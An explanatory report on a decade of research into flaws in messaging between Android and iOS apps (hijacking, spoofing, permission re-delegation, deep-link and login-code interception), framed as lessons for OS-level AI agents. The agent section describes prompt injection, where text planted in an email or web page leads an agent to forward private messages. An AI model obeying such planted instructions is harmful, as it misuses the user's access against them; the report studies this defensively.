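# Lessons from a decade of flaws in messaging between mobile apps for AI agents built into operating systems

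## How do phone apps exchange messages, and what changes when an AI agent does it for them?

Mobile operating systems such as Google's Android and Apple's iOS keep apps apart to protect, for example, a banking app from a free game on the same phone. Apps cooperate by passing messages, which let a gallery app hand a photo to an email app or a contacts app open an address in a map. Since 2011, security researchers have documented flaws in this messaging, mostly on Android. Phone makers now also build AI agents into the operating system. These agents use a language model to read what other apps show, decide what to do and act in those apps for the user. They do much of what apps used to do by messaging one another, and they have wider powers than apps, so the earlier research is a good place to look for problems they might have.

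### Isolation and permissions

Before smartphones, operating systems mostly protected users from one another. According to Roesner's university lecture *Mobile OS Security* (2015), this design assumed that users of the same machine might distrust each other and that an application was more or less trustworthy once someone had installed it. A program could therefore do anything that the person running it could do. Phone operating systems do not assume that installed applications are trustworthy.

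Android separates apps using Linux user accounts, which were designed to separate people sharing a computer. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives each app its own Linux user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then stops one app from reading another app's memory or private files. This isolation is called the sandbox, and to break out of it on a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel.

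An app can do little from inside its sandbox, so Android grants further powers one at a time, as permissions. Android's overview of permissions sorts them by risk. The system automatically grants *normal* permissions, such as the one for setting the wallpaper, when the app is installed. *Dangerous* permissions give access to private data or sensors, such as the calendar or the microphone, and require the user's consent. In 2011, users gave that consent when they installed the app. Since Android 6.0, as Android's *Runtime permissions* describes, the app has to ask while it is running. The system grants *signature* permissions only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission.

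*Privileged* permissions are for apps that come with the phone. The manufacturer puts these apps in a reserved system directory and, according to Android's *Privileged permission allowlist*, lists which of the permissions each may have. Since Android 9, the phone will not start if the manufacturer has neither granted nor denied one of them. An assistant that the manufacturer preloads can have these permissions from the first day, but an ordinary app from a store cannot get them by asking the user.

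A developer can also require other apps to hold a particular permission before they can call the developer's app. How much protection this gives depends on the permission's level. *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (Chin, Felt and colleagues, 2011) treats anything behind a normal permission as essentially unprotected, since any app can get one.

### How a shared photo reaches another app

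Android apps have no single entry point. They consist of components, which the system can start separately, and Android's *Application fundamentals* describes four types:

- An activity is a screen, such as the one for writing a new email.
- A service works in the background, for example to keep music playing.
- A broadcast receiver responds to announcements, such as the system's notice that the battery is low.
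- A content provider publishes an app's data under addresses that other apps can query. The phone's contact list works this way.

When a user picks a photo in a gallery app and taps "share", the gallery app cannot start the email app's compose screen directly, because the sandbox keeps the two processes apart. It hands the system an intent, which is a message that describes an action. The intent contains the action (send), the type of data (an image) and the photo's address. It is an *implicit* intent because it does not name the app that should receive it. Developers typically use *explicit* intents, which name the exact receiving component, inside their own apps, where they know the names.

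The system now has to find a recipient. Every app comes with a manifest, a file that declares its components. A component's entry can include intent filters, which specify the kinds of message it accepts. An email app might declare that its compose screen accepts "send" requests for any type of data. According to Android's guide to intents, the system compares the intent's action, data and category with the filters of the installed apps. If only one app matches, it opens immediately. If several match, the user chooses from a list, in this case picking email.

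The compose screen can receive messages from other apps only if its developer has *exported* it. For years, adding an intent filter to a component exported it automatically, so a developer who added one for the app's own internal messages also opened the component to every other app on the phone, perhaps without noticing. Developers of apps built for Android 12 or later must state whether such a component is exported.

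The gallery app attaches a temporary grant to the intent, which lets the email app fetch the photo from the gallery's content provider. The grant covers only that photo, and the provider can stay closed to all other apps. The user then finishes the email and sends it.

Nothing went wrong in this exchange, but the system guaranteed each app little about the other. Any app can declare a filter for images, so the gallery app's developer could not know in advance which app would receive the intent. The email app's developer cannot rely on its filter to block intents from unknown apps. Chin and colleagues stressed that filters are not a security mechanism, because a sender can give an intent any action except a few reserved for the system. Android 13 tightened the matching for apps built for it. If the recipient has any filters, even an explicit intent from another app must match one of them,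 but a sender can still write an intent that does.

### Borrowed identity, and links into apps

An app can create a pending intent, a token that lets another app send a prepared message with the creator's identity and permissions. To make a notification open a conversation, for example, a chat app prepares the message "open this conversation" and gives the token to the system's notification manager. When the user later taps the notification, the message goes out as if the chat app had sent it. A malicious app that obtains a token can abuse the creator's permissions. Apps built for Android 12 or later must declare whether a recipient may alter the message, and Android's guide recommends forbidding changes wherever possible.

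Apps can also receive messages through deep links, which open a particular place in an app. There are two kinds, and their security differs greatly. Some begin with a custom scheme, a prefix the developer made up to use in place of "https". Any app may claim the same prefix, and Christan (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries*, notes that Android cannot determine which app legitimately owns it. Other deep links use ordinary web addresses, and Android can check whether an app is entitled to open them. According to Android's *About App Links*, the website publishes a file that identifies the app's signing certificate. When the user installs the app, the phone fetches the file and compares the certificate it lists with the app's own. If they match, links to that site open in the app without asking the user to choose.

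iOS has the same trouble with custom schemes. Apple's *Defining a custom URL scheme for your app* warns that when several apps register one scheme, it is undefined which of them the system will open, and recommends links tied to a website instead.

In other respects iOS gives apps less freedom to address each other. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, a third-party app can reach data outside its own sandbox only through services the system provides, and signed declarations called entitlements control its access to user information and certain features. When a user shares a photo, it may go to an extension, a small program packaged inside the receiving app. The system launches the extension, isolates it from both apps and carries the messages between them, according to Apple's *Supporting extensions in iOS, iPadOS, macOS, and visionOS*. The extension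 has the same privacy permissions as the app that contains it and gains none from the app that called it. Chin and colleagues studied Android because it had the most sophisticated messaging of the smartphone platforms and therefore, they reasoned, offered the largest target. Most later research has also focused on Android, and its results do not necessarily apply to iOS.

### Hijacking, re-delegation and leaks

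In *intent hijacking*, an app receives a message meant for another. Chin and colleagues gave the example of a donation app whose "donate" button sends an implicit intent that is intended to open a payment screen. A malicious app can declare a filter that matches this intent. If the user picks the malicious app from the list of matching apps, or made it the default earlier because it did something useful, they enter their payment details into the malicious app's screen.

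*Intent spoofing* is the counterpart, in which an app sends a forged message and the recipient trusts it. For example, an app might stop uploading photos when the system broadcasts that the battery is low. To receive that broadcast, the app needs a broadcast receiver that accepts messages from outside, so other apps can also send messages directly to it. If the receiver doesn't check what kind of message has arrived, another app can stop the uploads even when the battery is full.

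In *permission re-delegation*, an app that has a permission performs a protected task for an app that lacks it. Felt, Wang and colleagues defined the problem in *Permission Re-Delegation* and gave the example of an app that may send text messages and offers other apps a "notify" function. A second app, which has no permission to send texts, calls the function. The first app sends the text, and the system allows it because the first app has permission. The user's decision about the second app therefore has no effect, even though every message reached the intended app and none was forged.

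An *inter-app data leak* happens when private data passes from one app to another that the user did not authorise to have it. Suppose a weather app with permission to read the phone's location broadcasts the user's town to update its own widget. A game without that permission can receive the broadcast. Felt and colleagues distinguished such leaks, which concern what happens to data that an app obtained legitimately, from re-delegation, which concerns who can cause a protected action. These failures can overlap, and the weather example is a leak by its result and a hijacking by its mechanism. Leaks can also happen without messages. Older Android apps could make their files readable by every app, which has caused both disclosures and re-delegation-like flaws, according to Android's sandbox documentation. Android forbids this practice for apps built for Android 9 or later.

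### The confused deputy

Permission re-delegation is a special case of a problem older than smartphones. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

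Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote the output was correct until the compiler received its licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because someone with proper access might want output in that directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, but no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, then found that some programs needed authority from more than two sources.

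Hardy's preferred answer was the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user who asks for output in a certain file must then supply the right to write there with the request. The temporary grant for a shared photo comes close to this, since the gallery app names one photo and gives access to it in the same step. A standing permission to send text messages is much more like the compiler's licence, because the app has it all the time, no matter who is asking.

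### An agent in place of the sending app

An AI agent can take the gallery app's place in this exchange. The user says, "Send Anna the photo from Saturday's hike." The agent looks through the gallery, decides which picture the user means, chooses between email and chat, opens that app, finds Anna's name, attaches the photo and sends it. An *OS-level agent* comes with the operating system or the device and has system privileges to do this work. A *third-party agent* comes from another developer and relies on general-purpose interfaces, such as those for debugging or accessibility. On Android, an OS-level agent may call functions that apps offer to agents (AppFunctions) or operate an app's screens on a virtual display (Computer Control).

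In the original exchange, the user chose the photo, the app and the person. *AOHP* (2026), a proposal for building an agent layer into Android, argues that existing operating systems assume apps will mediate between the user and the system in this way. An agent instead reads the state of apps, calls system functions and moves data between services on its own, often many times in one task. *ActReal* (2026) argues that because a system-level agent has to see screens, launch apps and reach information across them, the permission model must protect a wider boundary than the one Android's designers drew around single apps. It cites the Doubao Mobile Assistant, which is integrated into a phone's system, as an agent already in use. Other researchers have analysed that assistant for security risks.

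The agent also reads text that strangers wrote. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) assumes that the agent itself is trustworthy and that the attacker has no special privileges on the phone. The attacker can only place instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read during its task, an attack called *prompt injection*. A model that follows those instructions may forward a private message using access that the user gave it for something else. This looks much like the problem with Hardy's compiler, but it is probably worse, because the compiler received the file name in a place reserved for file names, while a language model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text and has to determine which to follow.

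Some of the old problems may shrink, because an agent that opens a particular app by name leaves no implicit intent for another app to intercept. Others could grow, because an agent looking at the gallery sees every photo on the screen, whereas the email app received only one. If the agent works by simulating taps, the receiving app may also be unable to tell the agent's actions from the user's. Each known failure needs to be checked to see how much of it remains when a language model chooses the data, the app and the recipient.

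## How often could another app intercept or forge a message?

In 2011, Chin and colleagues checked by hand how 20 popular Android apps sent and received messages, and found 34 exploitable flaws in 12 of them. Later researchers examined many more apps, and some also studied links between apps and Apple's systems. They also found that many apps would send a message to the wrong recipient or act on a forged one. These researchers all counted apps with a weakness but did not count people who had lost money or data because of it.

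### The sender's mistakes and the recipient's

Chin and colleagues sorted the flaws by which app's code is at fault. In *unauthorised intent receipt*, which mainly takes the form of intent hijacking, the sending app does not specify the recipient properly. In intent spoofing, the receiving app does not restrict which apps can send messages to one of its components.

How easily an app can intercept a message depends on the type of component the message is for. Any app can listen to an unprotected broadcast, and neither the sender nor the user gets any sign that it did. Messages that open a screen are harder to intercept because the user usually has to pick the malicious app, though its name may mislead them into doing so. In 2011, Android chose at random among the services that matched a message, and because services have no screen, the user had no chance to notice a wrong choice.

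An app that intercepts a message may gain more than its contents. It can send back a false answer if the sender expects one, and it also gains the access provided by any pending intent or temporary grant to read a file that the message contains.

Forged messages also differ in how much harm they do. Many only open a screen the user did not ask for. Others change an app's stored data or make the app return private information to the sender. Chin and colleagues thought services were at greater risk than screens because services rely more on the data in the message and offer more functions to whatever connects to them.

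### What ComDroid looked for

To find such flaws, Chin and colleagues wrote ComDroid, a tool that analyses an app's compiled code without running it. Working from compiled code let them study popular apps whose source code they could not get.

On the sending side, ComDroid follows each intent from where the app creates it to where the app sends it. It records whether the intent names its recipient and whether it carries extra data. It warns if the app sends an implicit intent without requiring the recipient to hold a strong permission. Normal and dangerous permissions don't count as strong because apps can get them too easily.

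On the receiving side, the tool looks for exported components that lack a strong permission. It skips the app's main screen, which has to be open to outside requests. It also warns about broadcast receivers that listen for a system announcement, such as a low-battery alert, but never check that the message they received is that announcement.

A ComDroid warning meant only that another app could receive the message or reach the component. The developer may have intended that, as with a map app that accepts addresses from any other app, and ComDroid could not tell. It could also miss flaws. If an app named the recipient in one branch of its code but not in another, ComDroid treated the intent as explicit. It did not check pending intents or temporary grants.

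### Warnings and confirmed flaws

Chin and colleagues ran ComDroid on 100 apps from the Android Market, Google's app store at the time. They took the 50 most popular paid apps and the free apps ranked roughly 51 to 100. The tool produced 1,414 warnings, 1,013 about intents and 401 about components.

Almost every app (97%) had at least one intent that could open another app's screen in place of the intended one, but on average only 27.7% of the intents that opened screens had this problem. In addition, 56% of the apps had a broadcast receiver that might accept forged messages, and 57% had at least one screen besides the main one that other apps could open.

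The researchers then picked 20 of the 100 apps at random and checked all 181 warnings about them. They read the disassembled code, used the apps and, where necessary, wrote test attacks.

| What the manual review found | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability that needs no mistake by the user | 20 |
| Vulnerability that works only if someone tricks the user | 14 |
| Programming bug that is not a vulnerability | 16 |
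| Could not be determined | 25 |
| False positive | 106 |

The first two rows add up to 34 vulnerabilities, so fewer than one warning in five was a vulnerability. However, only six of the false positives came from errors in the tool. In the other 100, another app could exploit the opening, but the effect was trivial, such as turning on a flashlight.

Excluding the cases that depend on tricking the user reduces the number of vulnerable apps from 12 to 9. In all 14 of those cases, a malicious app might open its own screen in place of the right one. Of the 20 remaining vulnerabilities, 15 involved forged messages and 5 involved interception, even though 124 of the 181 warnings were about interception. Counting only the warnings would therefore have been misleading about which problem was more serious in these apps. The proportions are rough because they come from only 20 apps.

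Some of the confirmed flaws could have serious consequences. One app displayed the owner's allergies, medication and emergency contacts on the locked screen for paramedics, and a forged message could remove this information. A bus app sent broadcasts with arrival information to its own components. Other apps could read these broadcasts, which might reveal the user's location. They could also send false ones that put invented stops and times on the map.

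Chin and colleagues also reviewed ten financial and commercial apps outside the main sample. These had few openings and their developers had clearly thought about security, but four of the ten still had vulnerabilities. One used an implicit intent to open a bank's login page, so a malicious app could have shown a fake page instead. In the other three, an attacker could have disabled features by impersonating a background service.

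### Why competent developers made these mistakes

Android finds the recipient of an implicit intent by matching a description, and nobody checks whether the matching app is suitable. In *Cruel Intentions*, a thesis on filtering Android's messages, Klepp (2020) compares this to a subscription in which each app chooses what kinds of message it will receive. A malicious app can therefore subscribe to any kind of message.

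The receiving component, in turn, cannot tell from an intent where it came from, as Gallingani, Gjomemo and colleagues point out in *Static Detection and Automatic Exploitation of Intent Message Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* (2015). A developer could require a permission from the caller or, in some cases, look up the caller's identity in code, but both were extra steps, and an app worked without them.

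Many of the flaws came from messages meant to stay inside the app. Developers used intents to pass messages between their own components, and often treated a made-up action name, perhaps beginning with the app's name, as a private address. The intent filter for such a message also exported the component, so other apps could send a false message as well as listen for the real one, as was the case in the bus app.

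Apple's design made this accident unlikely. Chin and colleagues noted that iOS apps used custom schemes only for requests from outside and had other mechanisms for internal messages. They recommended a similar separation for Android. For existing apps, they suggested that Android should first try to deliver an implicit intent inside the app that sent it, and that a filter alone should usually not export a component. These changes would have removed 7 of the 34 vulnerabilities without breaking any of the 20 apps. Android adopted a version of the second suggestion a decade later, in Android 12's rule on exporting.

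### Did apps check what they received?

A component that is open to other apps does no harm if it handles forged messages safely, but earlier tools had trouble telling whether it did. One tool, CHEX, flagged 254 apps in which outside data seemed able to reach a sensitive operation. When its developers checked by hand, they found that 48 were false alarms, either because the suspicious code could never run or because the app made the data safe before it got there.

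Gallingani and colleagues tried to remove such false alarms automatically. Their tool traced data from an incoming intent to the place where the app used it, and combined every condition and change along the path into a logical formula. It then used a solver, which looks for values that satisfy a formula, to determine whether any message could pass all the checks and still have the unwanted effect.

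The researchers tested 64 free apps from Google's store. The tool found a suspicious path in 29 of them, and for 26 of these the solver produced a message that worked when the researchers tried it. They looked only for flaws that let another app change what the user sees. In a personal finance app, for example, a forged message could display a web page the sender chose inside the app's screen, with no address visible. A user who trusted the app might well type card details there.

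Most of the apps checked incoming data, but only to avoid crashing when something was missing or malformed. Such checks don't stop a forged message that is correctly formatted. The other 38 apps may also be unsafe, because the researchers did not test for other kinds of flaw, such as forged database queries, and the tool simplified loops and skipped some paths through the code.

### Why nobody owns a custom scheme

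Links that use custom schemes have the same problem as implicit intents. Custom schemes have no registry like the one that gives each web domain a single holder, so several apps can claim the same scheme.

In 2011, Chin and colleagues pointed out that a malicious iOS app could hijack messages by registering another app's scheme. *Cracking App Isolation on Apple* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) showed that this worked. When two apps claimed the same scheme, iOS gave it to the last one to register without asking the user, while macOS gave it to the first. In one iOS test, the Facebook app sent the researchers' app a login token meant for a photo-sharing service. Their app passed the token on to the service's real app, so the login finished normally and the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. Apple's reviewers had approved the test apps for the store, and the researchers withdrew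 them straight after approval.

Xing and colleagues then scanned the 200 most popular iOS apps in their collection, which came from several store categories. Of these, 138 opened other apps through links, and the scanner flagged 106 as vulnerable. The researchers checked 20 of the flagged apps by hand and could exploit all of them. iOS gave an app no way to find out which app owned a scheme before opening it, so these developers had not been careless. By contrast, iOS could tell an app that received a link which app had sent it. Checking this would have exposed the forwarded login, but none of the scanned apps did.

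On macOS, the researchers collected 1,612 free apps and found further weaknesses, including in the shared password store. All 198 apps that used this store failed the scan, but when the researchers tested 20 of them by hand, two were safe because they deleted and recreated their entries. The password store on iOS did not have this flaw. Across macOS and iOS, the paper reports that at least 88.6% of the scanned apps that used the affected mechanisms were vulnerable. The share among all apps would be lower.

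Android asked the user to choose when several apps claimed a scheme, so Xing and colleagues considered it safe from this form of hijacking. But Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Insecurity of Mobile Deep Links of Android* (2017), found that Android did not ask if the malicious app was installed and the genuine one was not, or if the user had earlier made the malicious app the default.

### What a verified web link adds

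A verified link relies on who owns the web domain, because the phone compares the app's signing certificate with a file on the website. The developer has to publish that file and turn on verification in the app. A malicious app can still claim the same web address, but its author cannot put a file on someone else's website and does not have the other developer's signing key, so the phone can tell the two apps apart without asking the user.

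Liu and colleagues collected 164,963 popular free Android apps in 2016, about a year after Android introduced verification, and found 8,878 that registered web addresses. Only 415 of these had switched verification on, and 194, or 2.2% of the 8,878, passed it when the researchers checked the websites in January 2017. By May the number was 192.

Among the apps that had verification on but failed, the most common problem was that the website had no file (177 apps). In another 60 cases, the file did not list the app. Some failures may have been correct rejections of apps that tried to claim someone else's website, but the researchers did not separate these from honest mistakes. The opposite mistake occurred in 434 apps, whose websites had the file although nobody had turned on verification in the app.

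Android developers had little reason to set up link verification correctly, because an unverified link still worked. The user just had to choose whether to open it in the app or the browser. iOS refused to open unverified web links in apps, which seems to have made developers much more likely to set up verification. Liu and colleagues scanned about a million web domains and found 12,570 with a verification file for iOS and 1,833 with one for Android. Even so, about 15% of the iOS files had errors that would make verification fail.

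Android's prompt asking users which app should open a link also had a flaw. If a user chose to always open one link in a certain app, Android also gave that app the links to every other unverified web address it had registered. A recipe app that had registered a bank's address could therefore have received links to the bank. The researchers confirmed the problem on Android 7.1.1, the latest version at the time, and reported it to Google.

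Liu and colleagues concluded that the new links had made hijacking more likely overall. Websites had used ordinary web addresses for decades, so as soon as an app registered for some of them, all the existing links to those addresses could open the app. Among the million most popular websites, 45.6% had at least one link to a web address that the researchers classed as hijacked, compared with 0.5% for custom schemes. The 45.6% figure overstates the danger, because "hijacked" here means that several apps had claimed an address that should have belonged to one, and in many of these cases the phone would still have asked the user. Hijacking was possible because Android accepted web addresses from apps that had skipped or failed verification, although the verification method itself was sound.

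### From vulnerable apps to attacks

Of these researchers, Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring actual interception, because they searched Google's store for apps that had registered other apps' links. Apps often register the same link for harmless reasons. Many can open map coordinates, for example, and developers who use the same software library may register the same scheme without noticing. The researchers sorted the shared links by hand and excluded those with an ordinary explanation. This left 893 apps involved in conflicts over custom schemes and 1,593 involved in conflicts over web addresses.

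The paper describes these as malicious hijacking, but both numbers include the victims as well as the apps that took their links. Some of the conflicts were also accidents. A bank and six unrelated apps had all used the word "deeplink" as their scheme. Other cases are much harder to excuse. A small taxi app had registered a larger competitor's scheme and sent anyone who followed such a link to its own home screen. Another app, installed to open web links in the right app, logged every address it received. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many people these apps affected.

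There is even less evidence of harm for most of the other findings. To exploit them, an attacker would first have to get a malicious app onto the same phone, and in many cases that app would have to be active at the right moment or deceive the user. The research methods could not show how often this happened. Klepp cites a review of six years of research on intent security in which 73% of the works relied on static analysis, which examines an app's code without running it. Static analysis is a good way to find openings in thousands of apps, but it does not show whether anyone used them.

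The results also don't add up to a trend, as a comparison of the main figures shows.

| Study | Apps | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | 20 popular Android apps | Apps with a vulnerability confirmed by hand | 12 |
| Gallingani and colleagues | 64 free Android apps | Apps whose screen a forged message could change | 26 |
| Xing and colleagues | 200 popular iOS apps | Apps flagged for opening links that another app could hijack | 106 |
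| Liu and colleagues | 8,878 Android apps that registered web addresses | Apps that passed link verification | 194 |

The studies support the conclusion that the weakness was common in popular apps each time someone looked for it, but they don't show whether Android became safer between 2011 and 2015. The share of vulnerable apps is 60% in the first row and about 41% in the second, but Chin and colleagues counted many kinds of flaw, including some that work only if the user is tricked, while Gallingani and colleagues tested for one kind and required a working message. The last two rows concern links, and one of them covers a different operating system.

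### Making a stolen login code useless

Logins are one of the more dangerous uses of links between apps. Many apps let people sign in through OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives an app access to an account without showing it the password. The app opens the browser, where the user logs in. The login server then sends the browser to a link that leads back to the app and contains an authorisation code. The app exchanges this code for a token that gives it access to the account. If the link uses a custom scheme, a different app may receive the code.

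*OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017), also known as RFC 8252, is an official recommendation of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, on how apps should handle this. It recommends that developers prefer verified web links where the operating system offers them, because the system then guarantees which app gets the code. But login servers deal with many operating systems and do not control how any of them delivers a link, so the document also requires a protection that still works after another app has intercepted the code.

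This protection is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE):

1. Before the login, the app makes up a secret and keeps it.
2. The app sends the server a hash of the secret with its login request. A hash is a value that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to turn back into it.
3. When the app later exchanges the code for a token, it has to present the secret itself, and the server checks that it matches the hash.

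An app that intercepts the code does not have the secret, so the server will not give it a token. This protection works without anyone having to settle which app owns the link's scheme. The phone may still deliver the link to the wrong app, and the user's login may fail, but the interceptor cannot get into the account.

Denniss and Bradley required developers who use a custom scheme to base it on a web domain they control, with its parts in reverse order, as in "com.example.app". The phone does not enforce this, so another app can still copy the name, but the domain's holder then has good evidence when asking an app store to remove the copy.

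PKCE protects a code that the app still has to exchange for an access token, so it cannot help if the link already contains the token, as it did when Xing and colleagues intercepted the photo-sharing login. Denniss and Bradley advise apps against the version of OAuth that delivers tokens this way. PKCE also proves only that the app that finishes a login is the one that started it, so a malicious app could start its own login while pretending to be a well-known app. Denniss and Bradley therefore say that servers should not approve a request automatically just because the user approved the same app before, unless the server can establish which app sent it.

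PKCE does not protect links that carry other kinds of secrets, and developers still use custom schemes for them. On a phone running Android 17 in 2026, Christan found 18 custom-scheme registrations that handled sensitive data, including payment tokens, medical information and codes that activate a digital SIM card.

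## How did apps with permissions come to act for apps without them?

A message can reach the right app in the form it expects and still do harm if that app has a permission the sender lacks. This problem is called permission re-delegation, and the app that carries out the request is called a deputy. In 2011, Felt and colleagues measured how many Android apps could become deputies, built attacks on several preinstalled ones, and proposed a change to Android to stop such attacks. Other researchers soon proposed alternatives, which differed mostly in how they treated a deputy that has a good reason to help a less privileged app.

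### Apps with permissions and open components

Felt and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps in the Android Market and the 100 most popular paid ones. They read each app's manifest to see which permissions it requested and which of its components other apps could reach. They counted only services and broadcast receivers, because these can run in the background, where the user won't notice an attack. They left out components that required the caller to hold a permission.

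By this test, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, meaning they had a dangerous or signature permission as well as an open service or receiver. Of these, 303 had an open receiver and 97 had an open service.

An app at risk may not be vulnerable. Its open component may do nothing that needs a permission, or the app may check the caller in its code, which the manifest does not show. But only one of 50 randomly chosen apps with open components used such checks to protect a service or receiver.

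To find out whether the risk was real, the researchers examined the core apps, 11 of which were at risk. They wrote a tool that searched each app's code for a path from an open component to a system function that requires a permission, and then tested the paths it found. They found 15 working attacks on five apps, and none of the attacks showed the user anything. The attacks reached 13 protected functions. Nine of these required a dangerous permission, and one required a permission reserved for system software.

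The Settings app, for example, had a receiver that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when the user pressed a button in the app, but it accepted the same message from any other app. The clock app had a service that any app could use to start an alarm with no end time. The phone would then ring, vibrate and stay awake until the user killed the clock's process.

The core apps probably had more than 15 flaws, because the tool missed some kinds of call and the researchers could confirm only attacks with a visible effect. They did not build attacks on the 309 other apps at risk, so the study does not show how many of those were vulnerable. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

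Felt and colleagues described three ways in which an app becomes a deputy. Its developer may expose an internal function by accident, as in the Settings app. The developer may offer a function on purpose without foreseeing how another app could use it. Or the developer may try to limit what callers can do but get the limits wrong. In each case the developer has little reason to look for the problem, because it does not harm the deputy.

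### Shrinking the deputy's permissions

Felt and colleagues rejected Hardy's capabilities as a remedy for Android because a badly written deputy could use its own authority and ignore the caller's token. They wanted a defence that would work even if developers did nothing.

Their proposal, IPC Inspection, takes its name from inter-process communication, the general term for messages between running programs. It works as follows:

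1. An app starts with the permissions that the user granted it.
2. When another app sends it a message, the system reduces the recipient's permissions to those that both apps hold.
3. The sender's own permissions stay the same.
4. If the recipient then calls a third app, the system applies the same rule again, so the third app keeps only permissions that every app in the chain holds.

Suppose a deputy may use the internet, read the contacts and send text messages. An app that may only use the internet sends it a request. The deputy keeps what the two sets have in common:

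{internet, contacts, SMS} ∩ {internet} = {internet}

While the deputy handles this request, it can go online, but the system will block it from reading the contacts or sending a text. The sender therefore cannot use the deputy to do anything it could not do itself.

Receiving a message can only reduce a deputy's permissions. If a running copy of the deputy has only the internet permission left and then receives a request from an app that holds only the contacts permission, it loses the internet permission too and has none left. To prevent this, the system normally starts a new copy of the deputy for each request from a less privileged app, so the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions.

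Some apps, such as a music player that has to keep track of one playlist, cannot run as several copies. Such an app would lose permissions with every message until it closed, so a malicious app could disable it by contacting it. To prevent this, its developer would have to list the permissions that callers need, and the system would reject callers that lack them.

Felt and colleagues built IPC Inspection into Android 2.2, where it stopped all the attacks they had found. They deliberately left two gaps. First, a deputy could save a request and carry it out after regaining its permissions. They accepted this because they expected it to be rare in honest apps, and a malicious deputy could abuse its permissions without any request. Second, IPC Inspection does not apply to replies, so an app that asks another for information and receives a malicious answer keeps all its permissions while acting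 on it.

### A barcode scan that the rule blocks

IPC Inspection causes problems because many apps call more privileged apps for good reasons. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used the popular ZXing barcode scanner to identify bottles. Beer Cloud had permission to use the internet and the phone's location, but not the camera. Under IPC Inspection, a scanner started by Beer Cloud would lose its camera permission and could not scan anything.

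Blocking this request would not have protected anyone, because the scanner already asked the user before doing anything that needed a permission. To make the scan work again, Beer Cloud's developer would have to request the camera permission. The app could then use the camera by itself at any time, which is more access than it needed when it relied on the scanner.

The example also shows why Felt and colleagues exempted replies. After the scan, Beer Cloud sent the beer's name and the user's location to its server. The scanner had no location permission, so if its reply had reduced Beer Cloud's permissions, Beer Cloud could not have sent the location.

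To see how common such cooperation was, the researchers tried out 20 randomly chosen apps from their collection. Eleven either offered functions to other apps on purpose or called other apps, so they might need changes under IPC Inspection. Four exposed functions that their developers probably did not mean to share. One of these would load an update from any file another app specified. The sample is small, but it suggests that a strict rule would affect legitimate requests at least as often as requests to functions exposed by accident.

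Felt and colleagues suggested that the system could ask the user whether to temporarily restore a permission that a deputy lacked because of its caller. The prompt would name both apps. They did not build it, and said it would need usability studies. Android's later runtime prompts do not do this, because they concern the app that uses the permission, not another app that may have asked it to.

### Letting the deputy choose

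In *Quire*, Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues proposed a different solution the same year. Their system attaches to each request a list of the apps behind it, instead of reducing any app's permissions when a message arrives. The component that guards a sensitive resource then checks the whole list.

Suppose a malicious app without the location permission asks a map app for the phone's position. The map app passes the request to the system's location service, along with the malicious app's identity. The location service checks both apps' permissions and refuses because the malicious app lacks the one it needs. It refuses even if the map app's developer never realised that the function handling such requests was dangerous.

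A deputy can also leave its caller off the list and make a request solely on its own authority. A barcode scanner could do this to use the camera for an app that lacks camera permission. The scanner's developer would have to decide that this is safe, perhaps because the scanner asks the user first. Dietz and colleagues considered this option an advantage over IPC Inspection, which gives a deputy no way to offer a safe version of a dangerous function.

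An app could lie about earlier callers on the list, but adding names can only reduce what the request is allowed to do. An app cannot hide its own name from the next recipient, because Android identifies the immediate sender of each message. The deputy can also use the list to inform the user, as in a payment app the researchers built, where the confirmation screen could show which app had asked for the money.

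Keeping the list takes little time. On a Nexus One phone, it added about 70 microseconds to a call between two apps, or 21% in the worst case, when the call did nothing else. For a chain of ten apps, it added about a millisecond.

The main objection to Quire is that it relies on developers to use it correctly. In the prototype, they had to mark the functions that should carry the list and recompile their apps, although Dietz and colleagues said that a finished version would include the list in every message automatically. Even then, a developer who wrongly decides to act on the deputy's own authority brings the flaw back. Felt and colleagues pointed out that Quire helps developers avoid re-delegation but does not force them to.

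Quire also checks the list only when an app asks for something protected. If the map app has already stored a recent location, it can give this to the malicious app without contacting the location service. An information-flow system, which follows the data itself, is more likely to catch this, but Dietz and colleagues expected it to block more harmless transfers too.

### Rules for the whole phone

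IPC Inspection and Quire rely on the deputy being honest, but two malicious apps can cooperate to combine their permissions. In the Soundcomber attack, one app could record audio and monitor calls but had no internet access, while a second had internet access but could not record. Together they could capture a credit card number that the user spoke during a call and send it to the attacker. Under Quire, the second app could leave the first off the list.

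In 2012, Bugiel, Davi and colleagues addressed both problems in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* by moving the decision from the apps to the system. Their system keeps a map of the apps on the phone and the ways they have communicated, including through shared files, network connections and Android's own services. Before allowing a new connection, it checks whether the connection would complete a path that a policy forbids. For example, one policy stops an app that can monitor calls from communicating with one that can use the internet, unless one of the two already holds both permissions.

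App developers do not have to change anything, but somebody has to write the policies. Bugiel and colleagues suggested that Google could distribute rules against known attacks, and that companies could add stricter ones for their employees' phones. The system can stop an unknown attack only if the attack breaks an existing rule, whereas IPC Inspection needs no such rules.

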